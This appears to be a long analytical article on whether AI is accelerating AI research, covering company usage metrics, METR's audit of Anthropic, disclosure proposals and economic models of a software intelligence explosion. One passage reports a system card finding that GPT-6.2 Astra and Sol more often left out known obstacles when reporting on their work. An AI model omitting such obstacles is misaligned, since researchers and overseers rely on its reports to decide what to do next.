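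Anthropic's staff don't fully agree on how good Claude's code is, but many think it was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026. Claude also reviews every proposed code change. Anthropic tested this reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on Anthropic's website.

Chan and colleagues quote OpenAI and Google, which have also described their use of AI in general terms. OpenAI reports using AI assistance in "practically all parts of the company". Google reports using it in almost all work that involves coding, technical design or research ideas, "to different degrees depending on the task". These descriptions would cover both a researcher who asks a chatbot about an error message and one who hands a week-long project to AI.

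### How much of the research AI leads

The share of work that Claude "leads", with only high-level human supervision, comes closer to measuring research. Anthropic reports that this share rose from about 1% early in 2026 to 26% by August. *2027*, by the newsletter writer therandomarchivist, adds that Claude at least collaborated with the researchers on more than 90% of the tasks Anthropic measured.

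Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. If Claude tends to overestimate its contribution, the true level is lower than 26%. But a constant bias could hardly explain the whole rise from 1%, so the upward trend is more believable than the 26% figure.

Claude's share of projects can also rise without people leading less research. Suppose people still lead 100 projects, as before, and Claude adds 35 small ones that nobody would otherwise have started. Claude then leads 26% of the projects (35 out of 135). To tell this apart from replacement, we would need to know which projects mattered for the next model.

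In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Under this definition the system doesn't have to choose its tasks or work unaided. The company hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

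In practice, agents often need help. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Agents completed the rest without help, but those made up an even smaller share of all the tasks they attempted in this range, including failures.

OpenAI also measures how much its researchers use agents. By mid-August 2026, the research organisation ran 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, the agents' total running time was below the human total. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. OpenAI has separately reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding grew a hundredfold. Because a share can't exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less, so the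 increase partly reflects how little coding agents did at first.

All of these are measures of input. An agent that spends the night on a hopeless approach adds a workday to the total, just as one that finds a better training method does. Researchers also ran more experiments per person than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but they had much more compute.

OpenAI's researchers post fewer requests for technical help in one of the main internal channels than they used to, and as far as the company knows, they have not taken their questions to another channel staffed by people. One team stopped holding office hours for troubleshooting because so few researchers came. These changes may be better evidence than more striking figures, since nobody had a reason to inflate or reduce these numbers. They suggest that agents have taken over a real part of the work.

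OpenAI's agents have not taken over much of the planning. The company sorted their output by the kind of work it served. In January, most of it was code for research and infrastructure. By August, technical help and the monitoring of training runs had also grown a great deal, while high-level planning was still a tiny fraction. That might be partly because a plan takes far fewer words than a program. But OpenAI also says that people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

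### Naam's reading of OpenAI's chart

OpenAI also charts how often its agents succeed at the tasks researchers give them, grouped by how long each task would take a person. An AI classifier decides whether the agent succeeded, and the chart leaves out cases where the classifier was unsure. OpenAI says the success rates generally increased between January and July 2026. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Ramez Naam reads the results as essentially flat.

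The disagreement matters because METR's trend predicts a clear rise. If the time horizon doubles every 129 days, it grows about 2.6-fold in six months. If success also falls with task length as gradually as METR's data imply for Claude Mythos Preview, success on tasks that agents passed half the time in January should have reached nearly 70% by July. A flat line on OpenAI's chart would mean either that real research tasks improve much more slowly than METR's tasks, as Naam argues, or that the tasks changed.

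The tasks very likely changed. When researchers see that an agent can handle four-hour jobs, they start giving it ones that are vaguer or depend more on the rest of the system. Success rates within each group could then stay level even as the agents got much better. OpenAI reports that researchers now delegate more higher-level work, which supports this explanation but doesn't show how large the effect is. Testing old and new models on the same past tasks would measure it.

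Anthropic reports a more dramatic result on a similar measure. Claude Code's success rate on the most open-ended problems that Anthropic's staff gave it reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Claude judges these sessions as well. A session counts as successful if Claude clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction, so an employee who became less demanding or stopped checking closely would raise the rate. Anthropic warns that changes in the workload can also move the rate in the short term.

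### Tests with a fixed task

Tests with a fixed task avoid the problem of changing workloads. Anthropic gives each new model the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times.

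The factor of 52 is weak evidence about real training. As Anthropic itself points out, how much faster the code can get depends mostly on how slow it was to begin with. In the NanoGPT speedrun, by contrast, contestants had already spent nearly two years on the code when METR's agents started, and the best agent made it only about 1.5% faster. In a similar OpenAI test, GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's leading model of November 2026, cut the training time of a small model by an average of 42.87%, according to therandomarchivist. That is a speed-up of 1.75 times, but the gap between this figure and 52 does not mean that Claude is thirty times as good as Astra at this work.

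The comparison between models on Anthropic's task is more useful, since they all started from the same code. It shows a very large improvement within a year at rewriting code towards a known goal. The comparison with humans is weaker because the fourfold improvement is what a person achieves in a working day or less, and people tend to keep improving when they have longer, as METR found with its expenditure horizon.

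Anthropic reports that in its safety project on weak models supervising strong ones, two human researchers recovered 23% of the possible gain, while AI agents recovered 97% using about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed every experiment themselves. The goal was a method that works at production scale, but the winning method didn't transfer cleanly to models of that size.

Anthropic also tested whether Claude can choose what to do next, which none of the above measures. It went through real sessions from early 2026 in which a researcher and Claude were investigating an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing, and picked 129 moments where the researcher took what turned out to be a detour. Various Claude models saw the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model's step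 or the researcher's was better.

Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64%. With 129 moments, each figure has a margin of error of about eight points, so the models have probably improved, but it is hard to say by how much.

Anthropic chose moments where the researcher had gone wrong, which gives the models a large advantage. It also ran the test on 127 moments where the researcher's next move was already strong, and the models won only about 20% of the time. If Claude wins 64% of the weak moments and 20% of the strong ones, its suggestions beat the researcher's overall only if more than about two thirds of all moments are weak, which would make for a poor researcher. A good researcher might still gain a lot from asking Claude for a second opinion, provided they could tell which suggestions to ignore.

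### OpenAI's "High" class and Google's treadmill

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy for tracking dangerous capabilities, covers AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research) as well as biological, chemical and cyber threats. Under the April 2025 version, a model reaches the High level if it helps every OpenAI researcher about as much as a very capable mid-career research engineer would, compared with how they worked in 2024. The next level, Critical, requires either a superhuman research agent or progress from one model generation to the next at five times the 2024 pace, sustained for several months.

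OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) rated all three GPT-5.6 models below High. The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, published on 17 November, rated that model High and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol below it. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the card's description of Astra as the first model at this level that OpenAI has released externally. This wording leaves open whether an unreleased OpenAI model reached High earlier.

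High is far from self-sustaining acceleration. If every researcher had an excellent engineer as an assistant, research would speed up, but the researchers would still decide what the engineer should work on. The same card reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. This is a serious fault in a research assistant, because the researcher relies on those reports to decide what to try next.

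Google's leaders have used bolder language but given fewer numbers. On 14 October, co-founder Sergey Brin said Google was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill" (RSI is short for recursive self-improvement). He meant that researchers and models were working together to build the next models. According to therandomarchivist, chief executive Sundar Pichai said on Alphabet's earnings call two weeks later that AI was already helping Google train and release models faster, and that he expected further acceleration over the next year. This is recursive self-improvement in the broad sense, with people still doing much of the work, and neither man gave a speed-up factor.

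### Four times the output, less than twice the progress

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. By October, according to The Indian Express, employees who used the company's most capable internal model estimated in informal polls that they were around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier.

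Yet the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 found no sustained doubling of AI progress attributable to AI. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the card estimated that Anthropic's progress had sped up by a factor of at least 1.5. Estimates of the company's pace have since risen but remain far below what its staff report about themselves.

| Estimate at Anthropic | Factor | What it compares |
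|---|---|---|
| Poll of research staff, March 2026 | about 4 (median) | A person's own output with and without AI |
| Informal staff polls, October 2026 | about 12 | A person's own productivity with and without AI |
| Opus 5.5 system card, in thezvi | at least 1.5 | Pace of progress in the company's models |
| Haiku 5.5 system card, in thezvi | about 1.7 | Pace of progress in the company's models |
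| METR's November report, in The Indian Express | 1.9 | The same, with unreleased models included |

Exaggeration explains part of the gap. Anthropic expects that the true uplift in March was somewhat below 4, since respondents may not have thought carefully about the question and programmers are known to overestimate such gains. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier staff survey in the company's February risk report for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and concluded that it provided little evidence about the overall risk. It also treated the October polls as very weak evidence. Elsewhere, METR judged an uplift of more than 2 plausible for Anthropic's researchers, which is well short of 12.

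But the figures could differ even if every employee were right. If the fourfold uplift is accurate, it would only double the rate at which new methods are developed, assuming, as Cotra does, that labour and experimental compute matter equally. By MacAskill and Moorhouse's figures, better methods supply about three fifths of the growth in effective training compute, so doubling that contribution would make overall AI progress 1.6 times as fast.

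This falls between the estimates in Anthropic's two system cards. The match is partly luck, since the growth rates are rough and the calculation ignores that easy ideas run out sooner. Still, the calculation shows that one should expect a fourfold uplift to come with less than a doubling of progress. Cunningham and colleagues also use reported staff uplift to calibrate their model, and conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself.

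Both companies describe bottlenecks that limit the gain. At Anthropic, people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, and staff come up with far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort, and compute to matter more as other bottlenecks ease.

### How firm the doubling is

METR's estimated speedup of 1.9 times is close to a doubling, but a doubling "attributable to AI" has to exclude other causes of faster progress. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, with a lot of uncertainty. Four fifths of the rise from 1 to 1.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would bring the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier rate. METR's interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so a doubling due to AI is quite plausible.

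Cotra, who works at METR, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" set in its own safety policy. She bases this on her reading of the policy and METR's report. Her view is compatible with the September card, since METR had newer models to examine and the two tests may not be identical.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It is less sure about other causes, which probably played a large part in late 2025, when AI contributed less than it does now. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true factor were closer to 1.3 or 3. This range is wider than the statistical interval because it allows for doubts about the measure itself.

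The measure is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it might exaggerate how much the models have improved in general. The comparison period, March 2024 to October 2025, might also have been unusually slow. Epoch's index shows less recent acceleration than Anthropic's. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the writer Benjamin Todd guesses that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks, while Epoch's depends more on progress in advanced mathematics. He would watch Anthropic's more closely, because coding agents matter more for a feedback loop. That seems right for the link between AI research and AI progress, but it also means the factor of 1.9 may not apply to other abilities.

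The estimate also relies on three unreleased models that METR included, which finished training between July and October 2026. According to thezvi, someone who looked only at the public models could still argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at the old rate. The unreleased models make that argument hard to defend. If they turn out less impressive in use than in Anthropic's tests, the case for a lasting acceleration weakens.

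### What outsiders can check

A company that sells AI has an interest in appearing to be ahead, and Anthropic was preparing to list its shares when it invited METR in. But companies also have a reason to understate their progress, because a company that admits to passing one of its own safety thresholds takes on stricter safeguards and more attention from regulators. It isn't clear which incentive is stronger, and the answer may differ between a launch announcement and a system card. OpenAI's statement that over half of its agents' successful tasks in one range needed help is more believable because it is unflattering.

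METR's investigation is the best check so far, though a limited one. Its staff saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training and algorithms, and internal surveys, and they interviewed about 15 key employees. They had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, so confirmation bias is a less likely explanation for their finding. But Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the roughly 100-page report, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was allowed to say that it couldn't publish this evidence and whether a conclusion depended on it. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the points they would most want to check.

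Sam McCandlish of Anthropic defended the cuts in a statement that ETV Bharat reprinted. He accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing what drives the speed-up would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. The argument is self-serving but could still be correct. If so, that is a reason to show the evidence to auditors or governments in confidence rather than withhold it from everyone.

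Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring AI companies to report a standard set of figures to public authorities and independent auditors. Existing rules either don't properly cover AI that companies use internally or don't specify what to report. To show whether an intelligence explosion is likely, companies would report how much compute, data, slow experiments and hard-to-automate tasks limit their research. They would also report how they divide research spending between staff, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. Economists need that breakdown to estimate the returns to research effort. To show whether an explosion has begun, companies would report the fraction of research contributions that come from AI and how fast algorithmic efficiency is improving.

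Under the proposal, companies would also describe how they decide to give a new model a larger role in their research, who supervises the model, and where they rely on it for high-stakes decisions. They would report incidents involving internal systems as well.

Cunningham and colleagues have a shorter list, limited to what companies could feasibly publish. It includes the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside each company, the split of research spending, and the share of technical advances that AI produced. The share of advances AI produced would be far more informative than the share of code it wrote. To measure it, a company could list the changes that made its latest training run more efficient and record whether a person or AI had each idea, tested it and decided to use it.

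OpenAI says governments should require it and its competitors to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. Anthropic has promised a report on how fast it is moving and where that places it under its safety policy. But unless the companies agree on definitions, readers still won't be able to tell whether OpenAI's "intern" does a larger or smaller share of the research than a Claude that "leads" a quarter of it.

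## Economic models of AI that improves AI

Company records show how much AI helps with research now, but not whether progress would keep speeding up once AI did all of the research. To study that question, people use models, most of which economists first built to explain growth in other industries. In these models, better AI supplies more research labour, but each further improvement takes more labour to find than the one before. Whether progress keeps speeding up or slows down depends on whether the supply of labour grows faster than the amount needed for each improvement.

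Eth and Davidson's report for Forethought, a research group, contains the simplest version. A fixed set of chips runs one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough new ideas to double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, two researchers need three months to write them, and if the one after that takes 18, four researchers need 4.5 months. Progress then slows down even though the workforce doubles each time.

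If the second doubling instead takes only three papers and the third takes 4.5, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. If this pattern continued forever, infinitely many doublings would take eight months in total. The dividing line between fizzling and accelerating is when the number of papers needed doubles each time.

### The growth equation

Economists write the same idea as

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1 − *β*) × *E*^*λ*

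where *A* is the quality of the software, d*A*/d*t* is the speed at which it improves, and *E* is the amount of research labour. "Software" here means everything that makes AI better apart from more chips, including training methods, data and scaffolding.

The exponent *λ* measures how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at the same time. If *λ* is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Economists usually expect *λ* to be less than 1, because researchers duplicate each other's work and some steps have to wait for others. If *λ* is 0.6, doubling the researchers speeds up progress by about 50%. The exponent *β* measures how much harder new ideas get to find as *A* grows. If the number of researchers stays the same, every doubling of *A* divides the growth rate by 2^*β*, so the growth rate halves if *β* is 1.

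There is good evidence that ideas get harder to find. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) examined a range of industries, products and firms, and found that research effort was rising substantially while research productivity was falling sharply. In its best-known example, Moore's law, keeping up the regular doubling of chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

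That is less bad for a feedback loop than it sounds, because the extra researchers achieved a great deal. If density doubled every two years for four decades, it doubled 20 times. An 18-fold increase in researchers is a little over four doublings, so chip density doubled almost five times for each doubling of the workforce. Eth and Davidson cite similar estimates based on spending. Each time the total spent on hardware research doubled, the cost of computing halved about seven times, or about five times for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022, though they warn that these figures may be too high.

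This number of doublings is *r*, the returns to research effort. In the equation, growth stays steady when *λ* times the growth rate of labour equals *β* times the growth rate of *A*. So *r* equals *λ*/*β*, and one can estimate it by dividing the growth rate of *A* by that of labour. In the example with papers, *r* is about 0.6 when progress slows and 1.7 when it accelerates.

The chip industry had a high *r* without an explosion because better chips didn't automatically produce more chip designers. Under full automation, better AI software would automatically provide more AI researchers. If AI does all the research and the stock of chips is fixed, *E* grows in proportion to *A*. When models need less compute to run, the company can run proportionally more copies. When training becomes more efficient, the company gets a more capable model instead. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective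 number of researchers rises in proportion here too, but concede that this is potentially questionable.

Putting *E* = *kA* into the equation gives

d*A*/d*t* = *c* × *A*^(1 + *λ* − *β*)

where *c* is a constant. The growth rate is then proportional to *A*^(*λ* − *β*), which rises as the software improves if *λ* is greater than *β*, or in other words if *r* is above 1.

Here *r* always means the ratio *λ*/*β*, while Ord uses the letter for the whole exponent, 1 + *λ* − *β*. The two are easy to confuse because both pass 1 when *λ* equals *β*, but elsewhere they can be far apart. With *λ* at 0.6 and *β* at 0.3, the ratio is 2 and the exponent is 1.3.

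### Estimates of r

Nobody can measure *r* for fully automated research yet, so researchers estimate it by comparing how fast AI software improved with how fast the human workforce behind it grew. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill give central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. If those values held under full automation, research would accelerate.

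The uncertainty is large, however. The 90% intervals are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so only the last lies entirely above 1. Estimates that Eth and Davidson collect from related fields are just as scattered, including 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for image recognition and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic problem.

The data behind these estimates are also weak. Ho and Whitfill use the number of people who published papers in a subfield as a stand-in for research labour. This misses company researchers who publish nothing and people in neighbouring fields whose ideas AI researchers borrow. Leaving them out would not distort the estimates if these groups had grown at the same rate as the published authors, but nobody knows whether they did.

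Compute also grew enormously over the same years. Some software advances, such as the transformer (the network design behind today's language models), help only at large scale, so some of the progress credited to research may have come from more chips. That would make the estimates too high for a period in which compute stayed fixed. But most estimates ignore post-training and scaffolding, which would make them too low. They also measure training efficiency, although the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how much compute each one uses.

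On this evidence *r* could be on either side of 1, but its value matters much less in the short run than it does later. If *λ* is 1 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month, ten doublings, or a thousandfold improvement, take about eight months with *r* at 1.1 and about 14 with *r* at 0.9. Eth and Davidson work out an even less favourable case, with *r* at 0.7 and each doubling taking 35% longer than the last. Software still gets about 30 times better in the first year, which they think is roughly comparable to the current yearly improvement from software and chips together.

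### From a tenfold pace to infinity

To show how fast progress could accelerate, Chan and colleagues average the central estimates for the three subfields and get a *λ* of 1.40 and a *β* of 1.01. Because *λ* exceeds *β* by 0.39, each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long.

For the first doubling they use 4.5 months, the time in which software improvements currently double training efficiency. The second doubling takes about 3.4 months, the third 2.6, and the ninth only about two weeks. Growth is ten times as fast after log₂(10)/0.39 doublings, or 8.5. Rounding up to nine, the total time is

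4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

This is the source of their claim that a year of AI progress at today's pace could eventually take about five weeks.

The *λ* of 1.40 is suspiciously high. Taken literally, it means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, but the usual theory, as Ord presents it, doesn't allow *λ* above 1. Growth in compute or a miscounted workforce could explain it.

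The effect of correcting *λ* to 1 depends on whether *r* or *β* stays fixed. If *r* stays the same, *β* has to drop to 0.72, and the pace rises tenfold in about 23 months instead of 17. If *β* stays at 1.01, *r* falls to 0.99 and progress never accelerates. Keeping *r* fixed seems more reasonable, because we can estimate the ratio *λ*/*β* from past growth rates more reliably than either parameter separately. Still, the estimates can't support a date as precise as 17 months.

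By the same calculation, a century of progress in ten days requires a pace about 3,650 times today's. That takes log₂(3,650)/0.39 doublings, or about 30, so the software would have to become about a billion times as good. In the model, the pace reaches this level within 19 months of full automation, less than two months after it reaches ten times today's.

This is because infinitely many doublings, each taking 76% as long as the one before, add up to 4.5/(1 − 0.76) months, or just under 19 months. The thirtieth doubling ends about four hours before software quality becomes infinite. So in the model, the 3,650-fold pace doesn't last the ten days needed for a century of progress.

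The model reaches every finite speed-up, even a millionfold, before the same date in month 19. It can't be used to tell plausible speed-ups from impossible ones, so a 3,650-fold speed-up in the model is no evidence that one would happen in the real world. Economists have checked equations of this kind against growth of a few per cent a year. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the equations break down at the extreme, because researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and hardware speed is limited.

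Even the approach to infinity depends on a mathematical convenience. Ord points out that modellers usually make the speed of improvement proportional to a power of *A*, which leads to infinity at a finite date whenever the power is above 1. But suppose each AI researcher becomes more productive as the number of researchers grows, in proportion to its logarithm. The equation is then

d*A*/d*t* = *kA* log(*A*)

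and growth eventually overtakes any exponential but never becomes infinite. It would be very hard to tell from a few years of data which of these equations is right.

The model deserves more trust over a shorter range. Reaching the tenfold pace requires software about 360 times as good as at the start, which is a far smaller extrapolation than a billionfold improvement.

### Counting automated researchers

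Chan and colleagues' calculation starts from today's pace, so it leaves out the sudden increase in labour that full automation could bring. They estimate the size of the AI workforce separately, from the amount of text a company's computers can generate.

Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. OpenAI alone has enough inference compute to generate roughly 10^13 tokens a day. In RE-Bench, the test of research engineering, agents generated about 500,000 tokens on average in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues treat as one researcher's working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives

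10^13 / (5 × 10^5) = 2 × 10^7

or 20 million researchers. They allow for an error of a factor of ten in either direction, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. The leading companies currently employ thousands.

The estimate assumes that an AI system as good as a top researcher would need about as much compute to run as today's systems. That is doubtful, since the agents in RE-Bench did worse than people given eight hours. Eth and Davidson suggest that the first systems to match human experts might need thousands of seconds of computation for each second of an expert's thinking. In that case, ten million of them would do the work of only a few thousand people, at least until they became more efficient. The figure of 20 million also assumes that all of OpenAI's inference compute would go to running these systems, leaving none for customers.

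But even a much smaller workforce would be far larger than today's, which exposes another problem with a *λ* of 1.40. At that value, a thousandfold increase in researchers would immediately speed up progress by 1,000^1.4, or about 16,000 times, which nobody involved believes. Researchers estimated *λ* from fields whose workforce grew gradually, so the estimate provides very little evidence about the effect of a thousandfold jump.

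### A simulation with limits

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, include both the initial jump and an upper limit on software. They imagine a company that replaces every human researcher with 30 AI copies of equal ability, each thinking 30 times as fast, which gives it 900 times as much labour. They assume compute stays constant from then on and nobody pauses the work to check its safety.

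Like Cotra, Davidson and Houlden assume that labour and experimental compute matter equally, so multiplying labour speeds up progress only by the square root of that multiple. Thinking 30 times as fast therefore speeds up progress by a factor of 5.5. Having 30 times as many researchers speeds it up by a factor of only 2.8, because researchers who work in parallel get in each other's way (here *λ* is 0.6). Together, these make software progress about 15 times as fast. Surveys of AI researchers imply factors of about 10 to 28, but their samples are very small. Davidson and Houlden settle on a range of 2 to 32 with a median of 8, partly because weaker AI systems will already have used up some of the easy improvements.

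For *r* they start with the figure for image recognition and adjust it step by step:

| Adjustment | Estimate of *r* afterwards |
|---|---|
| Measured in image recognition | 1.4 |
| Up, because efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Up, for post-training improvements | 4 |
| Down, because compute for experiments no longer grows | 3 |
| Down, because there are no new, larger scales of hardware to explore | 1.7 |
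| Down, because software gets closer to its limits by 2030 | 1.2 |

Each adjustment is reasonable, but several are guesses, and they are large compared with the gap between 1.2 and 1. Without the adjustment for more capable models, the others would bring *r* down to about 0.6. Davidson and Houlden allow for this uncertainty by using a wide range for *r*, from 0.4 to 3.6. They estimate about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate after the initial jump, but this follows directly from the range, since about 58% of the values they draw from it are above 1.

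The last assumption is how far software can improve. Davidson and Houlden guess that a fully automated AI researcher might take 10^28 computing operations to train, whereas a human brain uses perhaps 10^24 in a lifetime of learning. Matching the brain would make training 10,000 times as efficient. Better data and learning methods could raise efficiency further, so Davidson and Houlden put the limit between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) above the starting point. In the simulation, *r* falls steadily as software improves and reaches zero at the limit.

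They then ran the model many times with values drawn at random from these ranges:

| AI progress at recent rates | Within a year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | about 20% | about 10% |

GPT-2, which could barely stay coherent, came out three years before ChatGPT, and ChatGPT came out three years before o3. So the most likely result would be a year of very dramatic progress, though far less than a century of progress in days.

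Most of the speed in a typical run comes from the initial jump. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has supplied half of recent AI progress, so achieving three years of overall progress through software alone requires six years' worth of software progress. At eight times the earlier pace, that takes nine months even if progress never accelerates further. With their median values, progress accelerates much more slowly than in Chan and colleagues' example, although *r* starts above 1 in both. Each doubling at first takes about 97% as long as the one before, compared with 76% in Chan and colleagues' example. Because Davidson and Houlden's *r* starts at only 1.2, it drops below 1 a sixth of the way to the limit, and progress then slows down.

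Barring a paradigm shift, Davidson and Houlden's simulation also rules out a century of software-driven AI progress at any speed. The effective compute behind AI models (actual compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) has grown about tenfold a year, so they note that 30 years of AI progress in one year would need efficiency gains of about 30 orders of magnitude, or a major paradigm shift. By the same conversion, a century of progress would need about 100 orders of magnitude, while the most generous limit they consider is 16. This doesn't settle what advanced AI could do for other technologies, which don't need a century of AI progress to advance by a century.

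Davidson and Houlden call their model a "back-of-the-envelope calculation" and put little faith in the exact numbers. They hold compute constant, which makes their estimates too low if companies keep adding chips. They also assume that extra labour can always make up for a lack of compute, which may make the estimates too high.

### Whether the loop already sustains itself

The models so far start with AI that does all of the research. Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition that one can also apply now, while people still do much of it. They ask how much research effort a company gains when its models improve, and whether that is enough to produce the next improvement at least as fast. Progress accelerates by itself if

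(return to research) × (gain in research effort from better AI) × (gain in AI ability from better algorithms) > 1

Each factor is an elasticity, the percentage by which one thing grows when another grows by 1%. The first, the return to research, resembles *r*, but its measure of research effort includes compute as well as labour. Algorithmic efficiency has recently tripled each year, and the number of researchers and the amount of compute have grown at roughly the same rate, so Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1.

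They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rises by about 6.5 points across many models whenever training compute grows 2.7-fold (a factor of *e*, the base of natural logarithms, which simplifies the formula). They assume that better algorithms help as much as more compute, so the third factor is 6.5. The condition then holds if the second factor is above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each additional point on the index must make the company's research more than about 15% more productive.

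In one round of the loop, a company makes its algorithms 2.7 times as efficient, and its next model gains 6.5 points. If each point adds 15% to research effort, the company then has roughly 2.7 times the effort. With a return of 1, that is just enough to find the next 2.7-fold improvement as quickly as the last one, and any more effort would make the loop accelerate.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so to reach the threshold, switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have had to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive. Nobody has measured that effect, so Cunningham and colleagues use a longer period. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no firm evidence that AI made programmers faster. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold uplift, which is about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). Reaching the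 threshold would have required about a tenfold uplift.

They conclude that AI progress does not yet sustain its own acceleration. The fourfold uplift is probably too high, which strengthens the conclusion. If a fourfold uplift only doubles research effort, because experimental compute matters as much as labour, the gain per point falls to about 4%.

The 9% figure is an average over more than a year, and the latest models may add much more per point than the early ones did. Cunningham and colleagues expect this, noting that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported a twelvefold uplift, double the figure from a few months before. These polls are too weak to show that the company has passed the threshold. But if the doubling was real and the models gained no more than five points in that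 time, the gain would have reached 15% per point, so the 9% average could soon be out of date.

The threshold is no more certain. Estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency grows range from 2.5-fold a year for pretraining at the largest scale to tenfold for all algorithmic improvements combined. The threshold rises to about 18% with the lower estimate and falls to about 7% with the higher one, in which case the historical 9% would already exceed it. Research effort may also have grown faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume, since companies now use far more compute to run AI researchers, and that would raise the threshold. The figure of 6.5 is also wrong if better algorithms and more compute aren't interchangeable.

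Another of their formulas gives a check that doesn't rely on what staff say about themselves. It multiplies the value of a better model, compared with more copies of the old one, by the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers. Older data suggest that one point on the index is worth about 15 to 30% more copies. Even at 30%, the product reaches 0.15 only if AI researchers take up about half of research spending. At 15%, they would have to take up all of it, leaving no money for human staff or experiments. No company publishes this share, but if it is well below a half, the loop probably doesn't sustain itself yet. This check is also rough, because the older data come from a 2023 study that combined results for different tasks and models.

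The calibration also leaves out a second loop, in which better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips and data to make the next models better. Cunningham and colleagues show that this loop can add to the first, and could in principle sustain acceleration even if AI contributed nothing to research. They leave it out because it works more slowly and nobody has good estimates of its strength. AI companies still get most of the money they spend from investors, so for now the loop depends on investors' expectations as well as on revenue.

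### Narrow and broad capabilities

Measuring ability with a single number also obscures the difference between narrow and broad capabilities. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, better algorithms improve both AI's narrow skill at improving algorithms and its broad capabilities, but only the narrow skill feeds back into research. AI research could therefore accelerate while AI's usefulness to a hospital or a building firm grew no faster than before.

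Broad capabilities will accelerate too only if the gains from better algorithms keep carrying over to them. Suppose the feedback on algorithms has a total strength of 1.2, and the carry-over to broad capabilities weakens by 0.3% for every 1% gain in efficiency. The combined strength for broad capabilities is then 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9, which is below the 1 needed for acceleration. Algorithms would improve faster and faster, while growth in broad capabilities would slow. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a shortage of data could cause this divergence. A program can generate unlimited practice in optimising code, but there's no similar supply of experience in running a factory.

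The split is less clear in practice. Skills whose results a program can check, including most of mathematics and programming, would probably improve together with the ability to improve algorithms. These skills have plenty of economic value, so acceleration would matter a great deal even if it were limited to these fields.

If AI can improve only some parts of its own training, the other parts limit the total gain, as in Brooks's arithmetic. When two processes each use half the compute and only one of them improves, training can never become more than twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates and then stalls until AI learns to improve the part that is limiting it. Some parts also have little room to improve. For example, code that already uses half of what a chip can do can at most double in speed.

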